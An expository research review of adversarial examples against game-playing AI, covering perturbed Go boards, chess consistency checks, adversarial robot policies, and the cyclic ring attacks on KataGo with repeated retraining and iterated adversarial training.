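Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added either one stone, with the other player passing, or one stone of each colour, so that the same player was still to move. They judged each change with an "examiner", a KataGo network searching deeply, with 800 visits. Its estimate of the winning probability had to stay within 0.1 of its estimate for the original board. When they added two stones, each one also had to pass this test alone. Every added stone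 had to lie in territory that one side already controlled, where an extra stone usually just wastes a turn.

The new stones might also mislead the examiner's own network, so Lan and colleagues had the examiner evaluate the move that was best before the change. If that move gave a higher winning probability than the examiner had found on its own, they used the higher probability.

They looked for two kinds of error. In a value attack, the target program's estimate is close to the examiner's on the original board but differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5 on the altered one. In a policy attack, the target picks a good move on the original board but a bad one on the altered board, lowering its winning probability by at least 0.5. The good move must still be good on the altered board, and the bad move must also have been bad on the original, so the added stones can't have changed which move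 is right.

In one position from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added stones at B19 and P1, both far from the fight, KataGo with 50 visits played at E11 instead. That move saves four black stones but gives up much more territory.

They attacked four programs on 99 games, some between programs, some between professionals, and some between AlphaGo Master and human champions. The table shows the share of games in which adding one or two stones made each program's network, used without search, err by at least 0.5 and by at least 0.7.

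| Program | Value error ≥ 0.5 | Value error ≥ 0.7 | Move costs ≥ 0.5 | Move costs ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

KataGo, by far the strongest of the four, was the hardest to trick into a bad move, but its value head was easier to mislead than Leela Zero's.

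A small amount of search did little to protect KataGo. In tests on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, policy attacks succeeded in every game when KataGo used up to 25 visits, and in 68% of games at 50 visits. Value attacks succeeded in 89% of games at 25 visits and 58% at 50.

These percentages make the networks look more fragile than they are, because they are shares of games, not of boards. An attack succeeds if it finds one bad board in a game, and each game had about 600,000 altered boards. If a network made a serious error on only one such board in 100,000, and the errors were independent, trying all 600,000 would still find one more than 99% of the time. The actual errors were more common. To find a value error of 0.5 in KataGo, the attack ran KataGo's network on an average of 6,152 boards per game. So nearly every game has such errors close to it, but a randomly chosen pair of pointless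 stones will rarely cause one. This fits the account by Ford and colleagues that adversarial examples are the ordinary mistakes nearest to a network's input.

The attack also took little compute. Besides those 6,152 boards, it needed 68 examiner searches of 800 visits each, for a total of about 60,000 network evaluations. KataGo uses about as many in 15 moves at 4,096 visits per move.

The attacks succeeded least often on games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, all of which AlphaGo Master won. Lan and colleagues suspected that a large lead is easy to judge, so they generated 20 games between KataGo and a version weakened by a limit of five visits. The one-stone policy attack failed in every game. The errors therefore seem to occur mainly near closely fought positions, whereas an image classifier is vulnerable around nearly every picture.

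To check whether the mistakes were obvious, Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and after discussion they agreed about the other 10% too. When the target played without search, the players could always tell that its new move threw away a win. With search, they could tell in only 70% of cases, because search removes the crudest mistakes. The players saw the correct move next to the bad one, which made the mistakes easier to spot.

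The method also worked on NoGo, a game played like Go except that captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. In 10 of 20 self-play games on a 9-by-9 board, the attack found errors that a conventional search program could recognise, although the network had won all 1,000 games against that program.

The examiner limits which errors the method can find. An altered board counts only if KataGo at 800 visits, with its hint, judges it correctly. Lan and colleagues therefore found errors that a moderately deep search can correct. Their method would miss a ring that KataGo still misjudges at 4,096 visits, because the examiner would misjudge it too.

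### The moves that led to the board

Go networks usually receive the current position and the last few before it. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, receives the latest eight positions. A stone that appears only on the current board therefore looks like a move just played. Wang and colleagues object that this makes the altered boards unrealistic, because they imply that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

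The point about easier ways to win concerns whether anyone could use the attack in a real game, not why the network makes the error. The implied history does matter. Lan and colleagues themselves report that policy attacks often work because the networks rely too much on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's policy head finds E1 even with the extra stones if the record shows White's nearby move at E3 as the last one played.

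In normal games, the last move is a good guide to where the next one should go, because strong players rarely waste a turn in settled territory. A network could learn to favour moves near the last one, and a pointless stone would then lead it to favour moves in the wrong place. This error would meet the definition of an adversarial example, but it would also come from applying a learned rule where it doesn't hold, and from the rarity of pointless moves in self-play.

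As a partial remedy, Lan and colleagues averaged the policy head's output over two versions of the game record that ended in different moves. This reduced the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on KataGo's network from 84% to 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games, and that of attacks with up to two stones from 100% to 89%. The move history must therefore account for some of the errors. It might account for more than this reduction, because the misleading record still contributed half of each average.

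A cleaner test would use a network that receives only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies such a network in chess, a version of Leela Chess Zero that other researchers had trained further to work without earlier positions. It performs as well as the original. The same approach seems feasible in Go, though the network would still need some information about earlier moves to apply the ko rule. Until someone tries it, Wang and colleagues' objection weakens but doesn't refute the policy attacks as evidence about how networks judge boards. It is less clear how far the objection applies to the value attacks, for which Lan and colleagues did not report a similar test.

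### Chess positions that must have the same value

There is a way to find errors without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of chess positions that must have equal values. If a program rates them very differently, it is wrong about at least one of them. They used four checks:

- **Turned boards.** Without pawns or castling rights, a chess position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board.
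- **Swapped colours.** If White and Black exchange positions and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the program itself considers best should hardly change its evaluation.

Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits, enough for it to play at a superhuman level. Evaluations range from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

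| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a checkmating attack. It estimated Black's winning chances at 68% before the move and 0% after it.

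The check that used turned boards failed most often, as we would expect if undertraining were the cause. Fluri and colleagues generated the positions for this check artificially, with no pawns and the same four pieces on each side, because pawnless positions are rare in master games. But they also compared each position with several turned versions and recorded the largest difference, which gave this check more chances to fail than the others.

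More search made Leela more consistent. With a single visit, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The share fell to 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200. Fluri and colleagues found large failures more often when they searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the positions with the largest inconsistencies, then recombines and alters them. At 1,600 visits, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions it tried had a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random positions.

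These failures are less like adversarial images than they may seem. Rotating a board barely changes the position's meaning, but it changes most of the squares, so the network's input changes a lot. Playing a forced or recommended move does change the board only slightly, but it also advances the game, so a search that starts after the move can look one move further ahead. Leela's rook move was an ordinary blunder that a deeper search exposed.

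Such inconsistencies also occur without a neural network. Fluri and colleagues also tested the engine Stockfish 15.1, which could evaluate positions with either a small network or handwritten rules. When both versions searched 81,000 positions per evaluation, the handwritten rules were about as inconsistent as the network on most checks. They were much more inconsistent on turned boards, where 6.9% of their evaluations differed by more than 0.5, compared with 1.8% for the network.

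*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) traced much of Stockfish's inconsistency to its search. It reproduced an earlier study's finding of many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15 when the engine looked only ten half-moves ahead. But when the engine looked 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real games, reflecting the board almost never changed its evaluation by more than 0.3 pawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results.

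The differences arose from the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which changes when the board is reflected. Stockfish's search skips lines that look irrelevant given what it has already examined, so a different order can lead it to examine different lines. When Martin and colleagues forced the same order on both boards at depth 10, 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared, as did 64% of those on real ones. At depth 20, the same change removed few differences completely but reduced about half to under 0.4. A few large differences remained unexplained, mostly in positions where one side was winning easily. Martin and colleagues call the behaviour a feature of the search, not a bug.

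This explanation is specific to Stockfish's type of search, so it doesn't account for Leela's failures. No one seems to have published a repeat of the checks on a 2025 or 2026 version of either engine. The closest recent study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested six general-purpose language models instead. The most consistent model gave similar evaluations for 10.6% of 500 pairs of rotated positions. Many answers described pieces that weren't on the board, such as a second white king, so the models were misreading the text that encodes the position.

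### Robots that fall over at the sight of an opponent

In the board games, the researchers edited positions directly, but an adversary in a real contest can change what its victim observes only through its own actions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied attacks made through such actions in simulated robots, and became the model for the attack on KataGo.

The victims had learned by self-play to compete in simple sports. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. Each robot's input includes the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims and trained an adversary against each, for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had trained. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

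The adversarial blocker lies on the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner usually falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To test whether the runner was losing because of the adversary's appearance, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting pose, so it could no longer tell what the blocker was doing. Against a normal blocker, this raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of its games. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, and barely obstructs it physically.

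Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner fails against any opponent unlike those in its training. They used two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp. Both won less than 1% of games as blockers and in a sumo contest, but 30% to 50% in a football penalty shootout. In most of these games, then, an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the victim fail.

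They also measured how unusual the victim network's activations were against each opponent, using a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions fitted to its activations against a normal opponent. The adversary produced the most unusual activations, but the randomly moving opponent's were only slightly more typical, and it hardly ever won as a blocker. In sumo between humanoid robots, even some normal opponents produced activations as unusual as the random one's. Unusual activations therefore accompany the failure but don't predict it well. This counts against the simplest version of the undertraining explanation, in which a network fails on whatever is unfamiliar. A more specific version is still plausible, because training against one kind of strange opponent doesn't necessarily prepare a robot for another.

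In the linear account of adversarial images, an attacker gains from having more inputs to change. Gleave and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing two sumo contests. The adversary controlled 24 of the victim's inputs when the robots were humanoid and 15 when they were four-legged "ants", and it did much worse with the ants. This comparison is weak evidence, because an ant is also harder to knock over. Czempin and Gleave's later experiment with irrelevant signals was a cleaner test because it varied the number of inputs within one game, and it also found that more inputs made attacks easier. A large number of inputs isn't essential, however. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) reports that such attacks also work in arguably simple settings.

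As with adversarial images, the adversary's poses in the robot attacks look meaningless to people and take little computation to find. But the change is large, because a blocker writhing on the ground looks nothing like a normal one. Wang and colleagues contrast these attacks with Go. A running robot can fall because of slight changes to its movements, so the adversary doesn't have to cause a large error of judgement. A Go program chooses among separate moves, and it loses a won game only by choosing clearly bad ones.

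### Why the cyclic attack is a poor match

The altered boards of Lan and colleagues are the closest match to adversarial images. The changes are small and usually look pointless, they exist for positions in most closely fought games, and finding them takes little compute. The cyclic attack has none of these features. It takes more than a hundred moves to set up, it needs a kind of position that ordinary games rarely contain, and people can see how the ring of stones relates to the error.

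Training the cyclic adversary also took far more computation than the attacks by Lan and colleagues, partly because its task was harder. The adversary had to reach its positions by playing against an opponent that chose its own moves, whereas Lan and colleagues placed stones where they wanted them.

Even so, a ring can meet the formal definition of an adversarial example. When Wu broke rings with a crosscut, KataGo stopped misjudging the position, although the group inside still couldn't escape. If the crosscut also left the true result unchanged, then undoing it changes only a few stones and turns a board that KataGo judges correctly into one it gets wrong. But this only works when the ring is already nearly closed, so it can't produce errors close to ordinary positions.

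## What retraining on exploit positions shows

If KataGo misjudges rings because its training games contained too few of them, training on more should fix the problem. KataGo's developers have tried this, and researchers have attacked the retrained networks several times. Each time, KataGo beat the attacks it had trained on but lost to a new one.

### Repairs to earlier blind spots

KataGo's developers had repaired other blind spots before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues describe how Go programs used to misread ladders, the long zigzag chases across the board, even when they examined thousands of positions per move. The programs also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. KataGo's developers dealt with both problems by writing conventional code that reads ladders and counts liberties, and feeding the results to the network.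 This kind of repair reveals little about the cause, because a network that is given the answer no longer has to compute it, whatever was wrong with it before.

The repair of the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening, is more informative because the developers changed the training games. Some self-play games started from positions in human games and other sources, and in some positions the search had to look harder at a move that might be unexpectedly good. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release note for networks trained this way, gives the share of outside material as 5% to 10%. The network still learned only from its own play. According to the note, the new networks might be slightly weaker in games against their predecessors, perhaps because they had more kinds of shape to learn.

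Missing training data seems to have caused the weakness in this opening. KataGo played it better after training on the extra positions, while the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained without them still had the weakness. By the time of their study, 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play.

An earlier experiment devoted a far larger share of training games to a single problem. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's early development, describes a week of training on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this the hardest Go problem ever composed, and earlier programs missed most of its key moves. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from lines that people had studied, and KataGo was given no hints about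 which moves were good.

After a week of training on 28 GPUs, KataGo could detect when a single liberty changed the outcome of the main fights. It found most of the surprising moves people had found and suggested three new ones. But it found one of the strangest moves only in the last few days, and its estimates in some lines were still badly wrong. In others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. So even a network that spends most of its training on one problem can still misjudge parts of it. Jane Street also left open whether a more general method could fix the weakness in large fights and unusual shapes, since this training had covered only one case.

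### A small dose of rings

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's main training run started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu had spent several hours picking positions from the adversary's games and adding contrasting versions, in which the same ring might have a different number of liberties or of eyes that look false but are real because the stones connect around the ring. As with the Flying Dagger, KataGo played both sides from the given position and learned from the result.

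Later the developers added ring positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported a dramatic shift in the network's predictions within two months. The predictions were still improving with each new network, although KataGo learned some kinds of ring more slowly than others.

The original adversary soon stopped working. It had won all 50 games at 200 visits against the last 60-block network from before the change. Against a 60-block network from May 2023, it won 5.9% of 2,000 games without search, none of 50 games at 32 visits and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. Networks of three different sizes and designs improved about equally from the same amount of new data.

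This took surprisingly few examples. According to Tseng and colleagues' figures, the training run produced about 266 million positions between those two 60-block networks. If the seeded games supplied positions in proportion to their number, 0.08% would be about 210,000 positions and 0.3% about 800,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because a game that starts in the middle has fewer moves left.

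The adversary might have failed only because retraining changed KataGo's habits. An experienced player who commented on the essay by Gleave and colleagues thought that the adversary had memorised its victim's habits, and that a program with different habits could escape without detecting the danger. But the adversary won every game against the earlier 60-block network, which it hadn't trained against either. Different habits alone were evidently not enough to save KataGo, and the change in its predictions about ring positions suggests real learning.

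### New attacks on the retrained networks

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in the game they show, the ring is at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The adversary improved more slowly than in the original attack. They guessed that it would need about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits, and thought that much more training on rings might make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the compute required.

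By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues continued training the same adversary for 1,098 GPU-days, periodically switching to KataGo's latest network. The adversary then won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The stones inside the ring had almost the same shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspected that retraining had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower attack.

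In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and from the gift attack, a superko trick that had also beaten the December network. This repair took effect faster than the first. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack won none of 200 at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network for just 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building larger, elongated rings. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising.

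Kellin Pelrine copied both ring attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrow attack at 512 visits, but won with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the narrow attack finally worked when he threatened to cut off the ring's "tail" with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. The move would have been worth playing even if he had not been attacking the ring, which may be why KataGo didn't search for further danger.

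The weakness to larger rings existed before the February repair, which did not remove it. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat older networks of the same design. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against that network. These results contradict one reader of the essay by Gleave and colleagues, who compared the repairs to squeezing a balloon, with each one merely pushing the weakness somewhere else. If that were right, networks from before a repair should resist the attack that works after it.

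### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, iterated adversarial training, starting from the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and then trained the adversary against the new victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary trials, a share of 20% or more often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go.

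The victims quickly learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, each winning more than 95% of its games at 256 visits. Each victim could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because the training data still included games from every earlier round. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though each adversary was a weak player that repeated one strategy. The final victim was also somewhat weaker at ordinary Go than the original network, losing 66% of their games at 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human.

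Every adversary continued to capture rings. The first round's adversary put a small living group inside the ring and led the victim to make an eye, while the second used a very large inner group. Later ones built inner groups that contained kos, and the last used a diamond of four stones. A player who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, because capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties is enough. The victims, however, had to learn each variation largely anew.

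No victim trained against the ninth adversary, which was used to test the finished defence. It won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

A developer can repair a known exploit with little compute, but finding the exploits to train on takes much more. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Each round of defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and each round of attack took between 238 and 1,195.

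### Attackers who had not followed the training

The ninth adversary built on its predecessors' training. To test an adversary without that advantage, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate one against only the final victim, starting from an early snapshot of the original adversary taken before it had converged on ring attacks. The new adversary still learned a ring attack, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Including the snapshot, its training took 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of the computation used to train the final victim.

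This attack relies on the bamboo joint, a normally reliable shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner connects by playing on the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one game. The victim forms its first bamboo joint on move 24 and has a large ring by move 102. For more than 100 moves the adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. At move 217 the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim keeps connecting, which uses up the ring's liberties, and after its last mistake at move 222 the adversary captures everything.

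Training for another adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few moves, which nobody has explained, and then builds an inner group much like the original adversary's.

The table compares the ring attacks. "Further training" excludes the training of the adversary that each attack started from, so it measures how much more training an attacker who already had that adversary would need.

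| Network attacked | Starting point of the adversary | Further training (GPU-days) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2022 | Random parameters | 2,223 | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 1,155 | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adversary from May 2023 | 1,098 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adversary from May 2023 | 293 | – | 75% | 56% |
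| After nine rounds | Eighth-round adversary | 1,005 | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Early snapshot without rings | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Original cyclic adversary | 211 | 91% | 5% | – |

If the repairs were using up the available exploits, finding new ones should have taken more compute. It did not for KataGo's own networks, and the attack on the May 2024 network took the least compute of the three. The comparison is rough, since the networks differed in design and the adversaries in how they trained. The nine-round victim does seem harder to beat when it searches deeply, since neither of the new adversaries could do it, although the ninth adversary could.

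### Quick repair and missing data

KataGo's fast recovery from the original attack seems to be strong evidence for undertraining, because a network that learns to handle a position from a few examples could evidently have learned it earlier. But retraining is also the standard defence against adversarial examples, and that defence is usually tested with new attacks. The repaired versions of KataGo did poorly against new attacks.

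If dangerous rings already arose in close to one game in a thousand, Wu's upper limit, adding them to 0.08% of games would not even have doubled the number of games with rings. Such a small increase would hardly explain such a large change. Wu concluded that rings must have arisen naturally in much less than a few tenths of a percent of games.

It is also possible that the added games taught the network more than natural games with rings, in which neither side might attack the ring. The added games began with the attack already under way, when even a short search was more likely to find the capture. If this explanation is right, KataGo lacked examples of attacks on rings more than it lacked examples of rings. Developers could test this by starting some training games from positions where a ring is under attack and others from positions where it is not.

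More ordinary self-play doesn't seem to help. When Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch, its weakness to the original adversary appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as the network improved. We would expect this from undertraining if ordinary games keep leaving out the same positions. However, Wang and colleagues noticed that an early KataGo snapshot often saved its groups by playing defensive moves it didn't need, much as beginners do. A stronger network wastes fewer moves, so it may lose more rings without judging them any worse.

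A simple lack of examples explains the nine-round victims less well. In the first round, the victim's results stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues continued to 61 GPU-days in the hope of reaching 100%, but didn't reach it. The final victim won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary throughout the last round. It played that opponent many times yet kept losing a few games to a strategy that a novice could learn to stop, so something besides the number of examples seems to have limited it. The network may have kept its faulty way of judging groups and learned exceptions for the rings it met most often.

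### New exploits and fragility

Adversaries found a new exploit after every repair to KataGo, much as they do with image classifiers. Apart from the gift attack, though, they kept finding exploits that involve rings of stones. Image classifiers can be fooled by small changes to almost any picture, and if KataGo were fragile in that general way, adversaries should have found many unrelated weaknesses.

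This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the adversaries could already exploit rings when their training began. Of those that Tseng and colleagues trained against retrained networks, only two started from the early snapshot without rings. One returned to rings and the other found the gift attack. Two runs are too few to estimate what share of KataGo's remaining weaknesses involve rings. Even the one that returned to rings still left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, as the early snapshot had.

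The adversary that begins by passing is the best evidence for some kind of fragility. The victim had trained for nine rounds against ring attacks, beginning with the original one, and then lost to an attack whose inner group closely resembles the original's. Other differences must have mattered, such as the adversary's long groups near the edge, which give the victim attractive moves elsewhere while the ring loses liberties. These differences cover much of the board, so they aren't small in the sense used for adversarial images. But the loss does show that training against one kind of ring doesn't make a network safe from that kind in every setting.

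### How many kinds of ring there are

Wu explains the repeated failures differently. Rings come in many distinct tactical cases, and a program can learn some but not others. An adversary exploits the first winning case it finds, so after a repair there are many others left to find.

By a rough count, there are tens of thousands of cases. If the ring can be one of three sizes, have a big eye, a small eye or none, and be solidly or loosely connected, there are 18 kinds of ring. The inner group may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing an outside group, making eyes or doing both, which gives 18 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations. If the ring, the inner group and the outside group can each have from two to nine liberties, the total rises to 162 × 8³ = 82,944. The estimated 210,000 to 800,000 positions added by May 2023 would then provide about three to ten for each combination, and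 many of these would be nearly identical because they come from successive moves of the same game.

On this account, undertraining would lead to quick repairs followed by new attacks of the same general kind, which is what happened. But ordinary capturing races also come in an enormous number of combinations, and KataGo plays most of them superbly without having seen each one. What it learned from those races carries over to new ones but not to rings. Wu's proposal about counting liberties can explain this difference, which the number of cases alone can't. If the network's counting method fails whenever a group closes on itself, the network would have to learn rings separately. His argument therefore relies on both a misgeneralised rule and missing data.

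This explanation could also fit any result, because a retrained network's success against the next attack can be attributed to enough examples and its failure to too few. To make a prediction, researchers need to define the kinds of ring before training starts and say which of them the network should then be able to handle.

### What the repairs did not control for

None of the defences trained heavily on a wide variety of rings. KataGo's developers collected positions from several sources but used them in well under 1% of games, partly to protect its ordinary strength. The nine-round defence used far more games against an attacker, but each round trained on a single adversary with a consistent style. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds never trained against a victim with more than 32 visits, because progress was slow or Tseng and colleagues had limited computing power.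 The next victims therefore trained against weak attacks.

The nine-round victims also started from a finished network, with a tenth of KataGo's default learning rate. All nine rounds of defence used only 1.3% as much computation as the original network's training. Retraining a finished network this lightly might add exceptions to the way it judges groups rather than replace it. A network trained on many ring positions from the beginning might instead learn a correct method. KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 are a partial test of this. They have a newer design, so they presumably did not inherit their parameters from the older networks, but 78% of the data that the project had generated by December 2023 came from before the ring positions were added.

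Chance affects the attacks as well. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. An adversary that Tseng and colleagues started from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million training steps. A failed attack may mean only that the attacker stopped too soon or chose a bad starting point. With one or two attempts on each network, the least compute used in a successful attack is a very uncertain measure of how robust the network is.

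### Holding out whole families of rings

A better experiment would divide ring positions into families, train on some, test on the rest, and then repeat with different families held out. Researchers could define the families by features visible on the board, such as whether the ring has an eye, whether the inner group contains a ko and whether bamboo joints hold the ring together. The test positions could be ones where the capture is close enough for a strong player or a deep search to establish the result with certainty. Researchers should pair each one with a nearly identical position in which a crosscut breaks the ring, so that a network can't do well just by rating every large group as less safe.

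The experiment would have to vary the share of games with rings separately from the number of ring families. For example, rings might appear in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of games and come from two, five or ten families. A control network would get the same number of games starting from unusual positions without rings, to test whether any added variety helps. Some networks should train from scratch and others should start from a finished network.

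Training from scratch need not take too much compute. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in 121 GPU-days, and it was clearly vulnerable to ring attacks. Training nine such networks, one for each combination of dose and variety, would take about 1,100 GPU-days, half the compute used for the original cyclic adversary. Smaller boards would reduce this further, though Tseng and colleagues advise against going below 13 by 13, where their attacks mostly stop working. These small networks are much weaker than KataGo, so the most informative conditions would need repeating at a larger scale.

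After each round of training, the researchers would measure the value head's error on the held-out families without search. They would also train several new adversaries and record how much computation each needed to win half its games at a fixed number of visits. All the adversaries should start from the same snapshot, one that does not already play ring attacks, so that any ring attack they used would have been learned during training.

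If undertraining is the main cause, errors on the held-out families should fall gradually, and fall most for families that resemble the training ones. Adding new families should help more than adding games from the same families, and attacks should become steadily harder to find. If the cause is a misgeneralised rule, errors should fall little at first and then drop across all the held-out families together. If the networks are fragile in the way image classifiers are, adversaries should keep finding exploits easily, even within the families used for training, and should often find ones without rings.

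Tseng and colleagues have one result that comes close to a held-out test. The adversary built to beat KataGo's December 2023 network makes a ring with a distinctive inner shape, and none of the nine-round victims trained against it. They still became better at beating it up to the fourth round, so some of what they learned carried over to an unfamiliar ring. They then stopped improving. They may have reached the limit of what such training can teach, or several of the later adversaries may simply have been weak.

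Attacks on KataGo's newer networks could extend the record of how much training an adversary needs to beat each one. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger design that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and KataGo added a still larger network to its training site in April 2026. If the added positions are gradually covering the different kinds of ring, an adversary with the same starting point should need more training to beat each new network than it needed to beat the previous one.

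## What search and transfer between programs show

To beat KataGo, an attack has to defeat its tree search as well as its network. If the error about rings were specific to one network, search should average out much of it, and separately trained programs should mostly judge the same positions correctly.

### When search can correct a network

Averaging shrinks independent errors but not shared ones. If the value head's errors are independent and typically about 0.5, the average over 4,096 positions is off by about 0.5 / √4,096 ≈ 0.008, but an error of 0.5 shared by a whole branch stays at 0.5. Trudeau and Bowling say that AlphaZero's search improves on the policy head as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

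Search can more easily repair mistakes made by the policy head alone. Sandmann and colleagues studied chess puzzles where Leela's network found the solution and then dropped it. In 97% of them, the value head rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy head's move. In those cases, a search only has to try the right move to find that it is better. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) likewise describes a game that AlphaZero plays optimally with search but considerably worse with its policy head alone.

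A misleading policy head can still delay the search. *Impartial Games* (2022) shows a chess position with a forced checkmate in two moves, where Leela's policy head at first favours a different move and the search spends time on the wrong line. The best-known case in Go is Lee Sedol's 78th move in his fourth game against AlphaGo in 2016. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the move was so unlike earlier games that AlphaGo's search missed its importance. AlphaGo then played poorly from moves 79 to 87 and lost.

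With rings, both heads are wrong. Suppose that White needs *k* precise moves to capture a ring, and that the search gives each of them a share *q* of the visits to the position where it is available. If the search always considers Black's relevant replies, the number of visits that reach the capture is about

N · q^k

where *N* is the total number of visits. With 4,096 visits and a share of 10%, about four visits reach a capture that takes three moves, but a capture that takes five moves would need about 25 times as many visits for even one to reach it. The shares change once the search finds the capture, but at first the bad result is only one among thousands of favourable estimates.

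### How much search the ring attack survives

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues then played 50 games at a million visits, where the adversary won 82%, and 50 at ten million, where it won 72%. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but KataGo clearly does better at both settings than at 4,096 visits.

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 search threads at once, which makes a program somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

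Some of KataGo's improvement came from mistakes by the adversary, which predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. The adversary lost nine of 50 games at a million visits, and Kellin Pelrine found that in five of those it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. Winning those five would have raised its win rate to 92%. When Wang and colleagues let the adversary simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, though the simulation needed from 10 to 100,000 visits.

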